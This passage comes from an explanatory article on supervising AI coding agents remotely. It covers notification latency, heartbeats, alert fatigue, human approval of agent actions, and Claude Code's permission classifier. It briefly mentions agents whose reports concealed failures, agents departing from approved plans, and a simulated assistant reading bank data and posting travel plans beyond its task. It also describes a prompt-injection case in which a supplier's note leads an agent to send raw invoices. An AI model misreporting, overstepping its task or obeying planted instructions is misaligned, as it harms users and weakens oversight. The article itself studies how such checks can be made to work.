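None of these guides gives a typical delivery time. Firebase offers developers statistics for their own apps, with separate counts for messages delayed by an offline phone, by Doze and by throttling. However, it counts a message as delivered when it reaches the phone, even if no notification appears on the screen. An average from one app would also be a poor guide to the delay for a particular operator, whose phone may be in a battery-saving mode when an urgent alert is sent. In the formula for the loop's total delay, *t*<sub>deliver</sub> has no guaranteed upper limit for push, so no safety plan should depend on a notification arriving within a minute.

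### When more updates make the screen older

Engineers who study remote monitoring have a measure for how old a screen is. Sanjit Kaul, Roy Yates and Marco Gruteser analysed it in 2012 under the name age of information. At time *t*, it is

$$\Delta(t) = t - u(t)$$

where *u*(*t*) is the time at which the source created the newest update that has arrived. If the computer sent an update at 14:02 and it reached the phone at 14:05, then at 14:10 the age is eight minutes. The age rises steadily until a newer update arrives. It then drops, though not to zero, because the new update has spent some time travelling.

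Old information on the phone's screen may still be correct. An agent that was waiting for an answer at 14:02 may still be waiting at 14:10. The information's age is the longest time it can have been wrong, and the phone can calculate that age without a network request.

It seems obvious that sending updates more often makes the screen fresher. The main finding of this research is that it does so only up to a point, after which updates form a queue and arrive old. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, survey the field and give a simple formula for the peak age, the age just before a new update arrives. On average,

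$$\text{peak age} = E[Y] + E[T]$$

where *E*[*Y*] is the average gap between one agent's updates and *E*[*T*] is the average time an update spends in the queue and in transit.

Suppose 20 agents share a slow link that takes an average of one second to send each update. With random arrivals and sending times, standard queueing theory gives these averages:

| Each agent sends an update every | Share of time the link is busy | Time in queue and transit | Peak age |
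|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 33% | 1.5 s | 61.5 s |
| 25 s | 80% | 5 s | 30 s |
| 20.5 s | 98% | 41 s | 61.5 s |

Shortening the interval between updates from 60 seconds to 25 halves the age of the information on the phone. If the interval is cut further, to 20.5 seconds, the age doubles, returning to what it was with one update a minute, although the agents now send almost three times as many updates.

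A status message of a few hundred bytes won't normally fill a modern connection, but long transcripts on a weak mobile signal might, and so might a software fault. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.225~v2.1.226 Major Updates* (2026) lists a fix for a fault that wrongly reported web sessions as stopped and resent a growing backlog of events at every reconnection. Another fix, listed in changelogs-info's *Claude Code*, was for a remote session that redrew its idle status twice a second. This could flood the channel to tmux, a program for managing terminal windows, and pause the terminal.

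If updates do have to queue, the newest can go first. *The Age of Information* (Yates and Kaul, 2016) analyses systems in which a new update replaces an older one, which is never sent. With a single source, more frequent updates then always lower the average age. With several sources, this method can give a higher average age than an ordinary queue, because in the paper's model one source's update can replace another's. In the example above, with an update from each agent every 25 seconds, the paper's formula gives an average age of 45 seconds, compared with no more than 30 for an ordinary queue. A server for 20 agents should therefore let an update replace only an older one from the same agent.

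Even then, the rule is safe only for snapshots, which are updates that describe the agent's whole current state. "Now on step 7" makes "now on step 6" unnecessary. But "deleted 300 customer records" stays important after the agent has moved on, and an approval request stays open until someone answers it. The software needs to keep all such events and let new updates replace only older snapshots.

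### Claude Code's Remote Control as an example

Anthropic's Remote Control combines polling, streaming and push notifications. According to Anthropic's documentation of November 2026, Claude Code on the operator's computer registers with the company's servers and polls them for work. Once the operator connects from a phone or browser, the servers pass messages in both directions over a stream. Push notifications reach the operator when the app is closed, though iPhone Focus modes and Android battery saving can delay them.

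Claude Code also withholds some notifications on purpose. It sends no push while the operator is typing in the connected terminal or has that window in front. Operators can also stop pushes whenever they are at the computer by having another program create a marker file when the screen unlocks and delete it when the screen locks. Claude Code sends no pushes while the file exists, so if the other program fails to delete it, the operator gets none while away from the computer.

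The connection can break in several ways, with different consequences for the agent:

| What happened | The session on the computer | How the connection returns |
|---|---|---|
| The laptop went to sleep | Stops until the laptop wakes | By itself |
| The network failed during an interactive session | Stays open | By itself when the network is back |
| The network failed in server mode, where one process serves several sessions | Ends when the process exits, after roughly ten minutes | Someone starts the process again |
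| A proxy, VPN or firewall refused the connection for more than three minutes | Stays open without Remote Control | Someone reconnects at the computer |
| The organisation switched off Remote Control during an interactive session | Keeps running without Remote Control | Someone reconnects after the organisation allows it again |

An open session does not always mean the agent is working. Claude's model runs on remote servers, so the agent cannot get its next step during a complete network failure, though a command it has already started may finish. If only Remote Control has stopped, the agent can continue all its work, but the operator cannot see or reach it through the app.

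### What a lost connection does not reveal

The message "Remote Control disconnected" does not indicate whether the agent is still working, so Anthropic advises checking the state of Claude Code on the computer. Someone away from the computer, such as on a train, cannot do this.

Better wording alone would not solve this, because silence from the agent looks the same on the phone whether the phone is offline, the company's servers are down, the computer is asleep, the process has exited, or the agent is working normally but its messages aren't getting through.

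The server can rule out some of these explanations. If the phone reaches the server, both are working, and the server can report when it last heard from the computer. A message such as "Your phone is online. Last contact with the computer: 14:02" narrows the five explanations to three. The operator can sometimes narrow them further by checking other sources, for example the shared repository. A new commit from 14:20 shows that the agent was working then. If there is no new commit, the agent may still be running a long test. Because some uncertainty will remain, someone has to decide in advance what the agent does when it loses contact.

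Software can also report that sessions have stopped when they are still running, as in the fault that Classmethod describes. An operator who trusted that status might have started a second agent on the same task, with both changing the same files. Anthropic's release notes describe an earlier fault in which Remote Control sessions ended without notice when the server removed an environment it had classed as idle. According to another set of Anthropic release notes, the disconnection notice in older versions gave only a numeric code as the reason.

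### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a small message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. With heartbeats, silence means something. If the session sends one every *h* seconds and the server reports lost contact after *k* intervals without any, the average time from failure to warning is

$$t_{warning} = \left(k - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)h$$

A failure happens, on average, halfway between two heartbeats. If heartbeats arrive every ten seconds and the warning comes after three intervals without one, it comes 20 to 30 seconds after the failure, or 25 on average.

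A smaller *k* gives faster warnings but more false ones. Twenty agents that each send a heartbeat every ten seconds send 172,800 a day. Suppose 1% arrive too late to count, independently of each other:

| Missed heartbeats before a warning | Mean time to a warning | False warnings a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 s | About 1,700 |
| 2 | 15 s | About 17 |
| 3 | 25 s | About one every six days |

Real delays come in clusters, because a bad minute on the home network affects several heartbeats in a row. The true number of false warnings would therefore probably be higher, and a careful developer would set *k* from measured gaps between heartbeats. Heartbeats between the computer and the server use no phone battery, so there is little reason to send them less often.

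Claude Code sends heartbeats of this kind. If an interactive session's heartbeats cannot reach the Remote Control server for about 30 minutes, the session disconnects and somebody has to reconnect it with a command. That is a sensible time to wait before giving up on a connection, but an operator needs to know much sooner that heartbeats have stopped arriving.

A heartbeat shows that a process is running, but not whether the agent is making progress. An agent stuck on the same failing test can keep sending heartbeats for hours. Each heartbeat should therefore include the current action, when it started and the number of the latest event, so that the operator can distinguish "in contact, last action finished 40 minutes ago" from "no contact for 40 minutes".

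### Time stamps and replay

The "last confirmed" time on the screen has to be the time the computer created the update. If the app uses the arrival time, a message that waited ten minutes in a queue will look new. The clocks on the computer and the phone may differ, so the server can compare both with its own and correct for the difference.

Products have begun to mark old content. Since 31 October 2026, according to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Code has shown a "Catching up…" line when the operator switches back to a cloud or Remote Control session whose messages are not yet up to date. The line means that the last message on the screen may be out of date. A timestamp next to it would also show whether that message is ten seconds or two hours old.

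An update with a recent time stamp can still be incomplete. Anthropic fixed a bug that kept Remote Control from streaming the transcripts of subagents, the helper agents that a session can start. Before the fix, the main conversation could be up to date while the subagents' work was missing.

If the software numbers every event, the app can detect gaps. For example, if the phone has events 1 to 41 and next receives 44, the app can request 42 and 43. After a disconnection, the app sends the last number it has, and the server replays what followed. If the server sends event 41 again, the app ignores it. The release notes for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, list fixes for messages that vanished silently as a connection closed and for subagent completion messages that were lost or appeared twice.

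Replaying missed updates in order can delay urgent requests. The 20 agents in the earlier example would produce 16,000 actions while the user slept for eight hours, and a phone processing them in order would reach an approval request from five minutes ago only near the end. The server should first send each agent's current state and all open requests, then the history.

The operator's answers also need numbers that identify the request they belong to, so that the computer can apply each answer once and discard duplicates. If the connection drops as someone taps "allow once" and no confirmation comes back, there is no way to tell from the phone whether the answer was lost or only the confirmation. If the app then resends the answer without an identifier, the computer could treat the second copy as permission for the next request. Remote Control has had a related fault in which, according to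 Anthropic, its server redelivered old work items after the connection had renewed its credentials. Until the computer confirms an answer, the phone should show it as sent but unconfirmed.

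## Which events should interrupt the operator

Even with a perfect connection, the software has to select the few actions that deserve an alert from the 2,000 that the 20 agents take each hour. An alert is a message meant to draw the operator's attention, whether or not it requires a decision. If most alerts need no action, people respond to them less and less, a decline known as alert fatigue.

### Why most alerts are false

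Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful. A detector screens every action, catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The 20 agents take 0.2 harmful actions an hour on average, so the detector raises 0.18 true alerts an hour. It also raises about 20 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real.

The general formula is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{ph}{ph + (1-p)f}$$

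where *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *h* the share of harmful actions that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags. Because nearly all actions are harmless, *f* matters far more than *h*. A detector that caught every harmful action would raise the share of real alerts only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting false alarms to 0.1% while still catching 90% of the harm would leave about two false alerts an hour, and 8% of alerts would be real.

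That second improvement requires a better detector. With the same detector, a developer can only raise the threshold, the score above which the detector sends an alert, and a higher threshold also misses more harmful actions. The table shows this tradeoff over 100 hours, in which the agents take 200,000 actions, 20 of them harmful. It is based on a standard model in which the scores of harmless and harmful actions follow two bell curves of equal width.

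| Harmless actions flagged | False alerts | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions missed | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 18 | 2 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 14 | 6 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 20 | 9 | 11 | 31% |

The strictest setting interrupts the operator about once every three and a half hours, but misses more than half of the harm.

An alert is worth sending if the chance of harm, multiplied by the damage the operator can prevent, outweighs the interruption. If checking an alert takes two minutes and catching a harmful action saves ten hours of repairs, an alert saves time on average when the chance of harm is above 2/600, or about 0.3%. Even the loosest setting saves time, since the operator spends 224 minutes on 112 alerts to save 600 minutes. But at 20 alerts an hour, checking would take 40 minutes of every hour. The saving also depends on the operator examining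 the 112th alert as carefully as the first.

### Alarm rates in control rooms

Refineries and chemical plants have target alarm rates, set out in the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 and in EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects them. The target is about one alarm per operator console every ten minutes, because an operator needs that long on average to evaluate a problem, correct it and see the measurement recover before handling the next alarm. About two alarms in that time is sub-optimal, and more than two is poor.

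The trade magazine Chemical Engineering gives the same upper limit of 12 alarms an hour over the long term. It explains that such targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the documents. They are informed judgements, and no experiment established the exact number. The Safety Centre used the third edition of the guide, and the fourth is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).

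The first detector would rate as poor at 20 alerts an hour, while two an hour would be well within the target. The same agents' 20 approval requests an hour would exceed the limit on their own, even though one every three minutes looked manageable.

Alarm rates at real plants have been much worse. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that investigators at an Esso site counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute. Network security teams have a similar problem. According to 2023 figures from the security company Vectra AI, cited in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026), these teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot act on 67% of them and consider 83% false.

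An average alarm rate can also hide short bursts of alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre observes that most alarm systems fail during a plant upset, when they should be most useful. It therefore sets a separate limit of ten alarms in any ten minutes. Agents that share a code repository or a test server can exceed this limit in seconds, because one broken server may stop all 20 agents.

### How people respond when most alerts are useless

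The largest body of evidence on alert fatigue comes from hospitals. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. If clinicians are overloaded, a hospital should send fewer useless alerts. If they grow used to an alert over time, the hospital should change how it looks or retire it.

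The study used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. They received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as flu vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Clinicians accepted less than 1% of the drug warnings.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, so two more would roughly halve the likelihood. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. The number of patients the clinicians saw made no measurable difference.

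Ancker and colleagues found little sign that clinicians simply grew used to an alert. Only one of six new reminders showed an early peak followed by a decline. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients who came late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. But six is a small number, and in an earlier trial they cite, response to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

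The study was observational, so the clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. No one checked which refusals were mistakes, and many were probably right, since doctors often have information that isn't available to the software.

Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia measured delay instead, by filming 551 hours of care in 2014 and 2015. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that 38 nurses looking after 100 children faced 11,745 alarms from bedside monitors. Of these, 50 (0.4%) were critical, close to the share of real alerts from the first detector. The median response took 10.4 minutes.

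Yet almost all of the alarms were valid. The monitor had measured the child correctly, but the nurse did not need to act. An alert about an agent can be useless in the same way, for example if it correctly reports a failed test that the agent is already fixing. More accurate detection would not remove such alerts.

The nurses reached the 50 critical alarms in about a minute on average. They evidently could tell these from other alarms, perhaps by the type of alarm or from knowing the child. An operator whose phone shows only that an agent needs attention has no such clue, so the notification should include the action and its target.

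*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) separates the effects of false alarms from those of missed problems. Compliance is how readily people act when an alarm sounds, and reliance is how far they trust its silence and attend to something else. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 trials.

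One group of students had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but caught only eight of the 40 failures.

Students with the false-alarm system took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for the perfect system and 0.37 for the one that missed failures, apparently because they checked the gauge each time before acting. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no alarm, and they did worse at the joystick task even while the alarm was silent. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas misses reduced only reliance.

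More than half of the alarms in the false-alarm group were real, compared with 0.9% or 8% in the running example. But the participants were students in a laboratory, and the failures came every minute or so, whereas harm from agents may be days apart. The gauge was also on the same screen, while a phone user who doubts an alert may need several minutes to find the evidence.

The calculation applies fully to agents because it depends only on the rates. Repeated alerts probably do similar damage, but the size of the effects may differ because a nurse has a professional duty to respond and knows what a low oxygen reading means, whereas an agent can do something its operator has never seen before. Operators also have an advantage over nurses because they can often remove the cause of an unwanted alert, for instance by changing what the agent may do without asking. A nurse cannot do the same for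 a restless child who keeps setting off the monitor.

### An operator away from the control room

The ten-minute target is based on an operator who is on shift, awake and sitting at a console, with a colleague to take over when the shift ends. The IChemE Safety Centre limits its benchmarks to industries with centralised control rooms and tells everyone else to adjust them. For a person with a phone, the adjustment has to start with how quickly people look at notifications and how much the interruption disrupts them.

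Martin Pielot, Karen Church and Rodrigo de Oliveira followed 15 phone users for a week in a study published in 2014. The participants received about 64 notifications a day, mostly from messaging and email apps, and typically viewed them within minutes, even with the phone on silent. The sample is small and old, and looking at a notification takes less time than judging a database change, but the study suggests that people already get many notifications before agents add any. Agents sending 20 alerts an hour over an eight-hour day would add 160, more than tripling the daily total.

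Gloria Mark, Daniela Gudith and Ulrich Klocke reported a laboratory experiment with 48 participants in 2008. People interrupted while answering emails finished sooner than the others, with no loss of quality, but reported more stress, frustration and time pressure. Counting only lost minutes may therefore understate the harm an alert does. The experiment was short, however, and is weak evidence of how interruptions affect someone restructuring a large program, who has more to remember when returning to it.

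Both studies concern people who could look at the phone. A sleeping operator may not see an alert for eight hours. In that time, even the better detector, which has a 0.1% false alarm rate and catches 90% of harmful actions, would send about 16 false alerts and 1.4 true ones. Waking the operator for all of them would be intolerable. An operator who silenced them would sleep through at least one true alert on about three nights in four, assuming harmful actions occur at random.

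An operator who is driving, by contrast, gets the alert immediately but can't answer it safely. Software that treats quick replies as a sign of a good operator rewards answering while driving.

Conklin and colleagues propose adjusting the threshold for alerts to what the operator can handle at that moment. In their example, a submarine sailor with other duties also watches a security display covering nearly a thousand networked devices. The software would estimate the crew's workload from data the vessel already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby ships, and would separately estimate the exposure to attack. A high workload would raise the threshold only for minor alerts, while high exposure would lower the threshold regardless of workload.

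Nobody has tested this design, and the researchers call its central claim a hypothesis. Keeping the two estimates separate is still useful for agents. A phone could infer from a calendar, a driving mode or the time of day that its owner is unavailable, but the owner's absence doesn't make an agent with access to the live database any safer. The better response is to restrict what the agent can do until someone is available.

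### Rules for choosing alerts

**An alert should interrupt the operator only when the operator can act on it.** In control rooms, an alarm by definition covers only problems that require an operator's action. For each proposed alert, the designer should be able to write down what the operator would do about it. If the answer is "review the change when convenient," the item belongs in the list of agents instead. Plants review existing alarms the same way, ask the operators about them, and then work out which alarms the new rules would have produced over the past month. A developer can run the same test on an agent's logs before changing any notification.

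**Alerts should be ranked by harm and by the time left to act.** An alert helps only if the operator's response can take effect in time and the operator would not have checked the phone soon enough without it. Suppose a response takes effect three minutes after the event, and the operator checks the phone every 30 minutes. Alerts then matter most for problems with between three and 30 minutes left. Problems that leave less time need an automatic response, and those that leave more can usually wait for the next check.

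| Event | Harm if nobody acts | Time left | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent is deleting live customer records | Permanent loss | Seconds | Software pauses the agent, then alerts the operator |
| An agent has rented 50 servers for a test | A growing bill | Minutes | Sound and vibration |
| An agent asks to install a testing library | An idle agent | No deadline | Silent notification or next batch |
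| An agent has finished the documentation | None | No deadline | Entry in the list |

Control-room guidance recommends giving about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. If a larger share is high priority, either the plant is grossly unsafe or somebody assigned the priorities badly. Likewise, if half of an operator's alerts about agents are marked urgent, either the agents are grossly unsafe or the priorities are badly assigned.

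**Repeated alerts from one cause should be merged.** When a package server fails and stops 20 agents, the operator needs one alert with a count of the agents affected. Industrial plants also filter out "chattering" alarms, which switch on and off rapidly, by requiring a condition to last for some time before the alarm sounds. Operators there can shelve a nuisance alarm for a limited time. It then returns by itself, which is safer than muting it because people forget to turn muted alarms back on.

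Merging events can hide a separate fault. If 19 agents have stopped because of the server and one because it deleted its own configuration, an alert that reads "20 agents have stopped" hides the one that matters. The software should merge only events with the same error, and it should alert again if the problem gets worse. Repeating the same message does little good. In a study by Ancker and colleagues, clinicians who had dismissed a reminder once dismissed 88% of its repeats.

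**Other events can be batched.** A doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* wanted a single alert once all the blood tests ordered for a patient were back. Similarly, an operator could get one message when all parts of an agent's task are ready for review.

Batching works better for notifications of finished work than for approval requests. In the running example, each agent asks for approval after about an hour of work. If the phone delivers requests every half hour, a request waits 15 minutes on average, which leaves an average of four of the 20 agents idle. Receiving ten requests at once may also encourage the operator to approve them without much thought.

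If nobody answers an alert, the software must send it to a second person while that person still has time to act. If the harm becomes permanent after 30 minutes and the second person may need 10 minutes to respond, the alert must reach them by minute 20. If two people each have an independent 70% chance of answering in time, the chance that at least one does is 91%. The gain is smaller if they are in the same meeting or time zone, because they are then likely to miss the same alerts.

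The second person also needs access to the session and enough knowledge of the project to judge it. Conklin and colleagues point out that a submarine may be unable to reach its experts on shore just when its crew is busiest. A developer who works alone has nobody to escalate to. In both cases the system needs a safe default for when nobody answers.

### Claude Code's two switches

Claude Code follows the first of these rules fairly well and leaves most of the others to the operator. According to Anthropic, in November 2026 it had two notification switches and no settings for individual events. One switch covered permission prompts and questions, which fits the first rule because they always give the operator something to do. The other covered whatever the model selected as worth reporting.

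The operator therefore cannot use the settings to rank events. The same switch controls alerts for a request to run a code formatter and a request to delete a database column, so an operator who turns it off to avoid the formatter alerts also misses the deletion alerts. The two switches also don't let the operator merge alerts from several sessions, hold minor ones for an hourly batch, or name a colleague to receive those that go unanswered.

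Permission prompts wait indefinitely, but some other dialogs time out. One example is the choice of model that Claude Code offers on the phone when the current model refuses a request on safety grounds. If nobody answers within five minutes, the dialog disappears and the session goes on with no action taken. The operator can change or remove this limit, which is worth doing if they often need longer to reach the phone.

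Someone typing in the connected terminal can hardly miss a prompt, so withholding pushes during that time is a cruder version of the highlighting rule tested by Klößner and colleagues. The optional marker file is riskier because it silences pushes even when the operator is working in another window. A developer absorbed in a spreadsheet may get no push and also miss the prompt in the terminal behind it.

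The operator can ask for more specific alerts in the prompt, such as a push notification when the tests finish. This works for events the agent can recognise, but a request to be told "if anything goes wrong" relies on the agent to recognise its own mistakes.

### When no alert arrives

A phone may be quiet because nothing has happened, because an alert was lost, or because the monitoring system didn't flag an event as worth reporting. The detectors in the table miss between 2 and 11 of every 20 harmful actions, and the operator can't distinguish those misses from periods when the agent did nothing harmful.

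The risk is greater when the agent decides what to report. If it mistakes a folder's contents for temporary files and deletes the folder, the same mistake leaves it no reason to report the deletion. Notifications are therefore most likely to fail when the operator needs them. The reports an agent does send can also be misleading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites earlier work on agents whose reports concealed failures.

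Students in an experiment by Dixon and colleagues used an alarm that missed most failures, but they overlooked only 5% of the failures it missed. The researchers had told them which kind of error to expect, and they could see the gauge themselves. Their joystick control suffered because they kept watching the gauge. An operator who has left the desk to avoid watching cannot compensate for missed alarms this way.

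Some alerts should therefore come from software outside the agent. This software can alert the operator to deletions, spending, access to live systems, and the signs of trouble that can help sort the list of agents, such as changes outside the task's folder. It will miss the kinds of events its designers didn't anticipate.

A scheduled message helps the operator notice lost alerts. If a summary is due at six every evening and doesn't arrive, the operator knows that alerts may not be getting through either. Developers can also trigger a harmless test event once a week and check that the alert reaches the phone.

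Neither method finds harm that the detector missed. Conklin and colleagues would log everything the software handled without a person and have people regularly review a sample. With the first detector, about one in every 100,000 actions that pass without an alert is harmful, so an operator who checked 20 of them at random each day would find a harmful one about every 14 years. It makes more sense to review actions that scored just below the alert threshold, along with every deletion or payment that produced no alert.

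## How well people judge approval requests

Approval requests prevent harm only if the operator refuses the dangerous ones, and approval fatigue makes that less likely.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or tiredness more than growing trust in the agent. These accounts don't show how many dangerous requests people approve, which researchers can measure only by planting such requests.

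### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its permission classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action in place of a person.

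The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed. Subtraction gives the other figures:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

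Testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, so a person's approval is a weak second check. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. With only 116 cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

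If all 937 commands the classifier blocked had instead gone to the tester as ordinary prompts, the 800 in the top row (85%) would have run. This matters for any product that passes suspicious actions to a person. A warning on the prompt might have changed some of these decisions, but the experiment did not test one.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue could explain the decline, but it cannot explain most of the approvals, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The decline may also have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were quicker and less careful from the start. Anthropic does not report whether it chose at random when to show the dangerous prompt, which would help to separate the two explanations.

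Anthropic sells the classifier and ran the comparison, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence. The testers could not lose any data of their own, and a developer who could lose real customer records may check requests more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. The experiment did not test approvals on phones. People probably judge requests no better there, but this is a guess.

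The head-to-head comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so an approver who refused everything would score 100%. A full comparison would include how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier each refused.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% in March 2026. The company sees the 97% rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

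If most commands are safe, a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Let *q* be the share of requests that deserve refusal, *c* the share of those that the operator refuses, and *r* the share of acceptable requests that the operator refuses anyway. Then

$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - qc - (1-q)r$$

If one request in 1,000 deserves refusal, an operator who catches every bad request and one who catches none can have approval rates only 0.1 percentage points apart. A 3% refusal rate is 30 refusals per 1,000 requests, so at least 29 would have some other cause, such as a clumsy method or a change of mind. The experiment is much better evidence of poor scrutiny than a high approval rate, because every tester faced a command that deserved refusal.

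People reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They probably give plans more thought than commands, because a plan usually arrives before the work starts, while they still have the task in mind, and describes the work in terms of what they asked for. Rejecting a plan can also produce a better one, whereas refusing a command interrupts work already under way.

But a plan also contains more to object to. If it involved 16 separate choices, and people objected to each as often as they refuse a single command (3%), they would reject 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39). Many rejections may also be requests for a different design rather than safety objections, so the gap between 3% and 39% is weak evidence at best. Approving a plan also doesn't determine what the agent does later. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents often depart from their plans.

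Many people avoid these decisions. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. It also found that 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. In June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance.

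*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear (a few reports belong to both groups). One such prompt asked to run `python3 setup.py`, which doesn't reveal what the script does, like `npm run migrate` on the approval card. The reports can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, because they leave out sessions without incidents. They do show that some prompts give too little information for even an attentive user to judge the request.

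### When bad requests are common

People did considerably better in two smaller experiments that showed them many more bad requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. Some requests were harmful only because of earlier steps. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

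Each group of 20 volunteers used a different display:

| Display | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instruction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

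In the invoice case, the last display stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and linked this statement to the steps that produced the file. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The gain from organising those facts, from 32.5% to 24.2%, may be due to chance. After adjustment, the gain was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 malicious requests with each display.

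Better displays also led people to refuse more legitimate requests. If one request in 1,000 were malicious and the rates in the table still applied, replacing the short description with the consequence display would prevent about 0.3 unsafe approvals per 1,000 requests and add about 58 needless refusals. The rates would probably differ, though, because half the requests in the study were malicious, which gave people reason to be suspicious.

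In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including reading bank transactions and posting publicly that the user was travelling. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach.

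Another group received only ten prompts, because a model had already allowed the other eight actions. All seven overreaching actions were among the ten, so participants should have refused most of the prompts they saw. They still approved 46.1% of these seven actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that answered all 18 prompts. The study's main tests did not compare these two groups, and the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that fewer prompts improved judgement. The exercise took only about 11 minutes, and fewer prompts might help more over a working day, when fatigue has time to build up.

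The remaining participants wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which returned most decisions to them. They then approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about. Overall they blocked about 20 percentage points less than people who decided on every action, and Yan cannot explain why they approved more. They still reported a similar sense of control, which suggests that an operator who feels in control of an agent may not be.

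These experiments differ from Anthropic's in their participants, tasks and wording, so the rarity of bad requests can't explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 59.6%. But an operator with a phone is closer to Anthropic's testers in one respect, because both see long runs of harmless requests before a dangerous one.

### How the permission classifier works

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with the classifier. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Users can still switch to manual approval. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

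As Anthropic described the system in March, an action passes through up to four steps:

1. Claude Code allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and actions that the user's own narrow rules permit. It suspends rules broad enough to let any command through.
2. It allows edits inside the project folder, because the operator can review them later in the project's saved history.
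3. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a fast filter that answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the filter flags an action, the model assesses it again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

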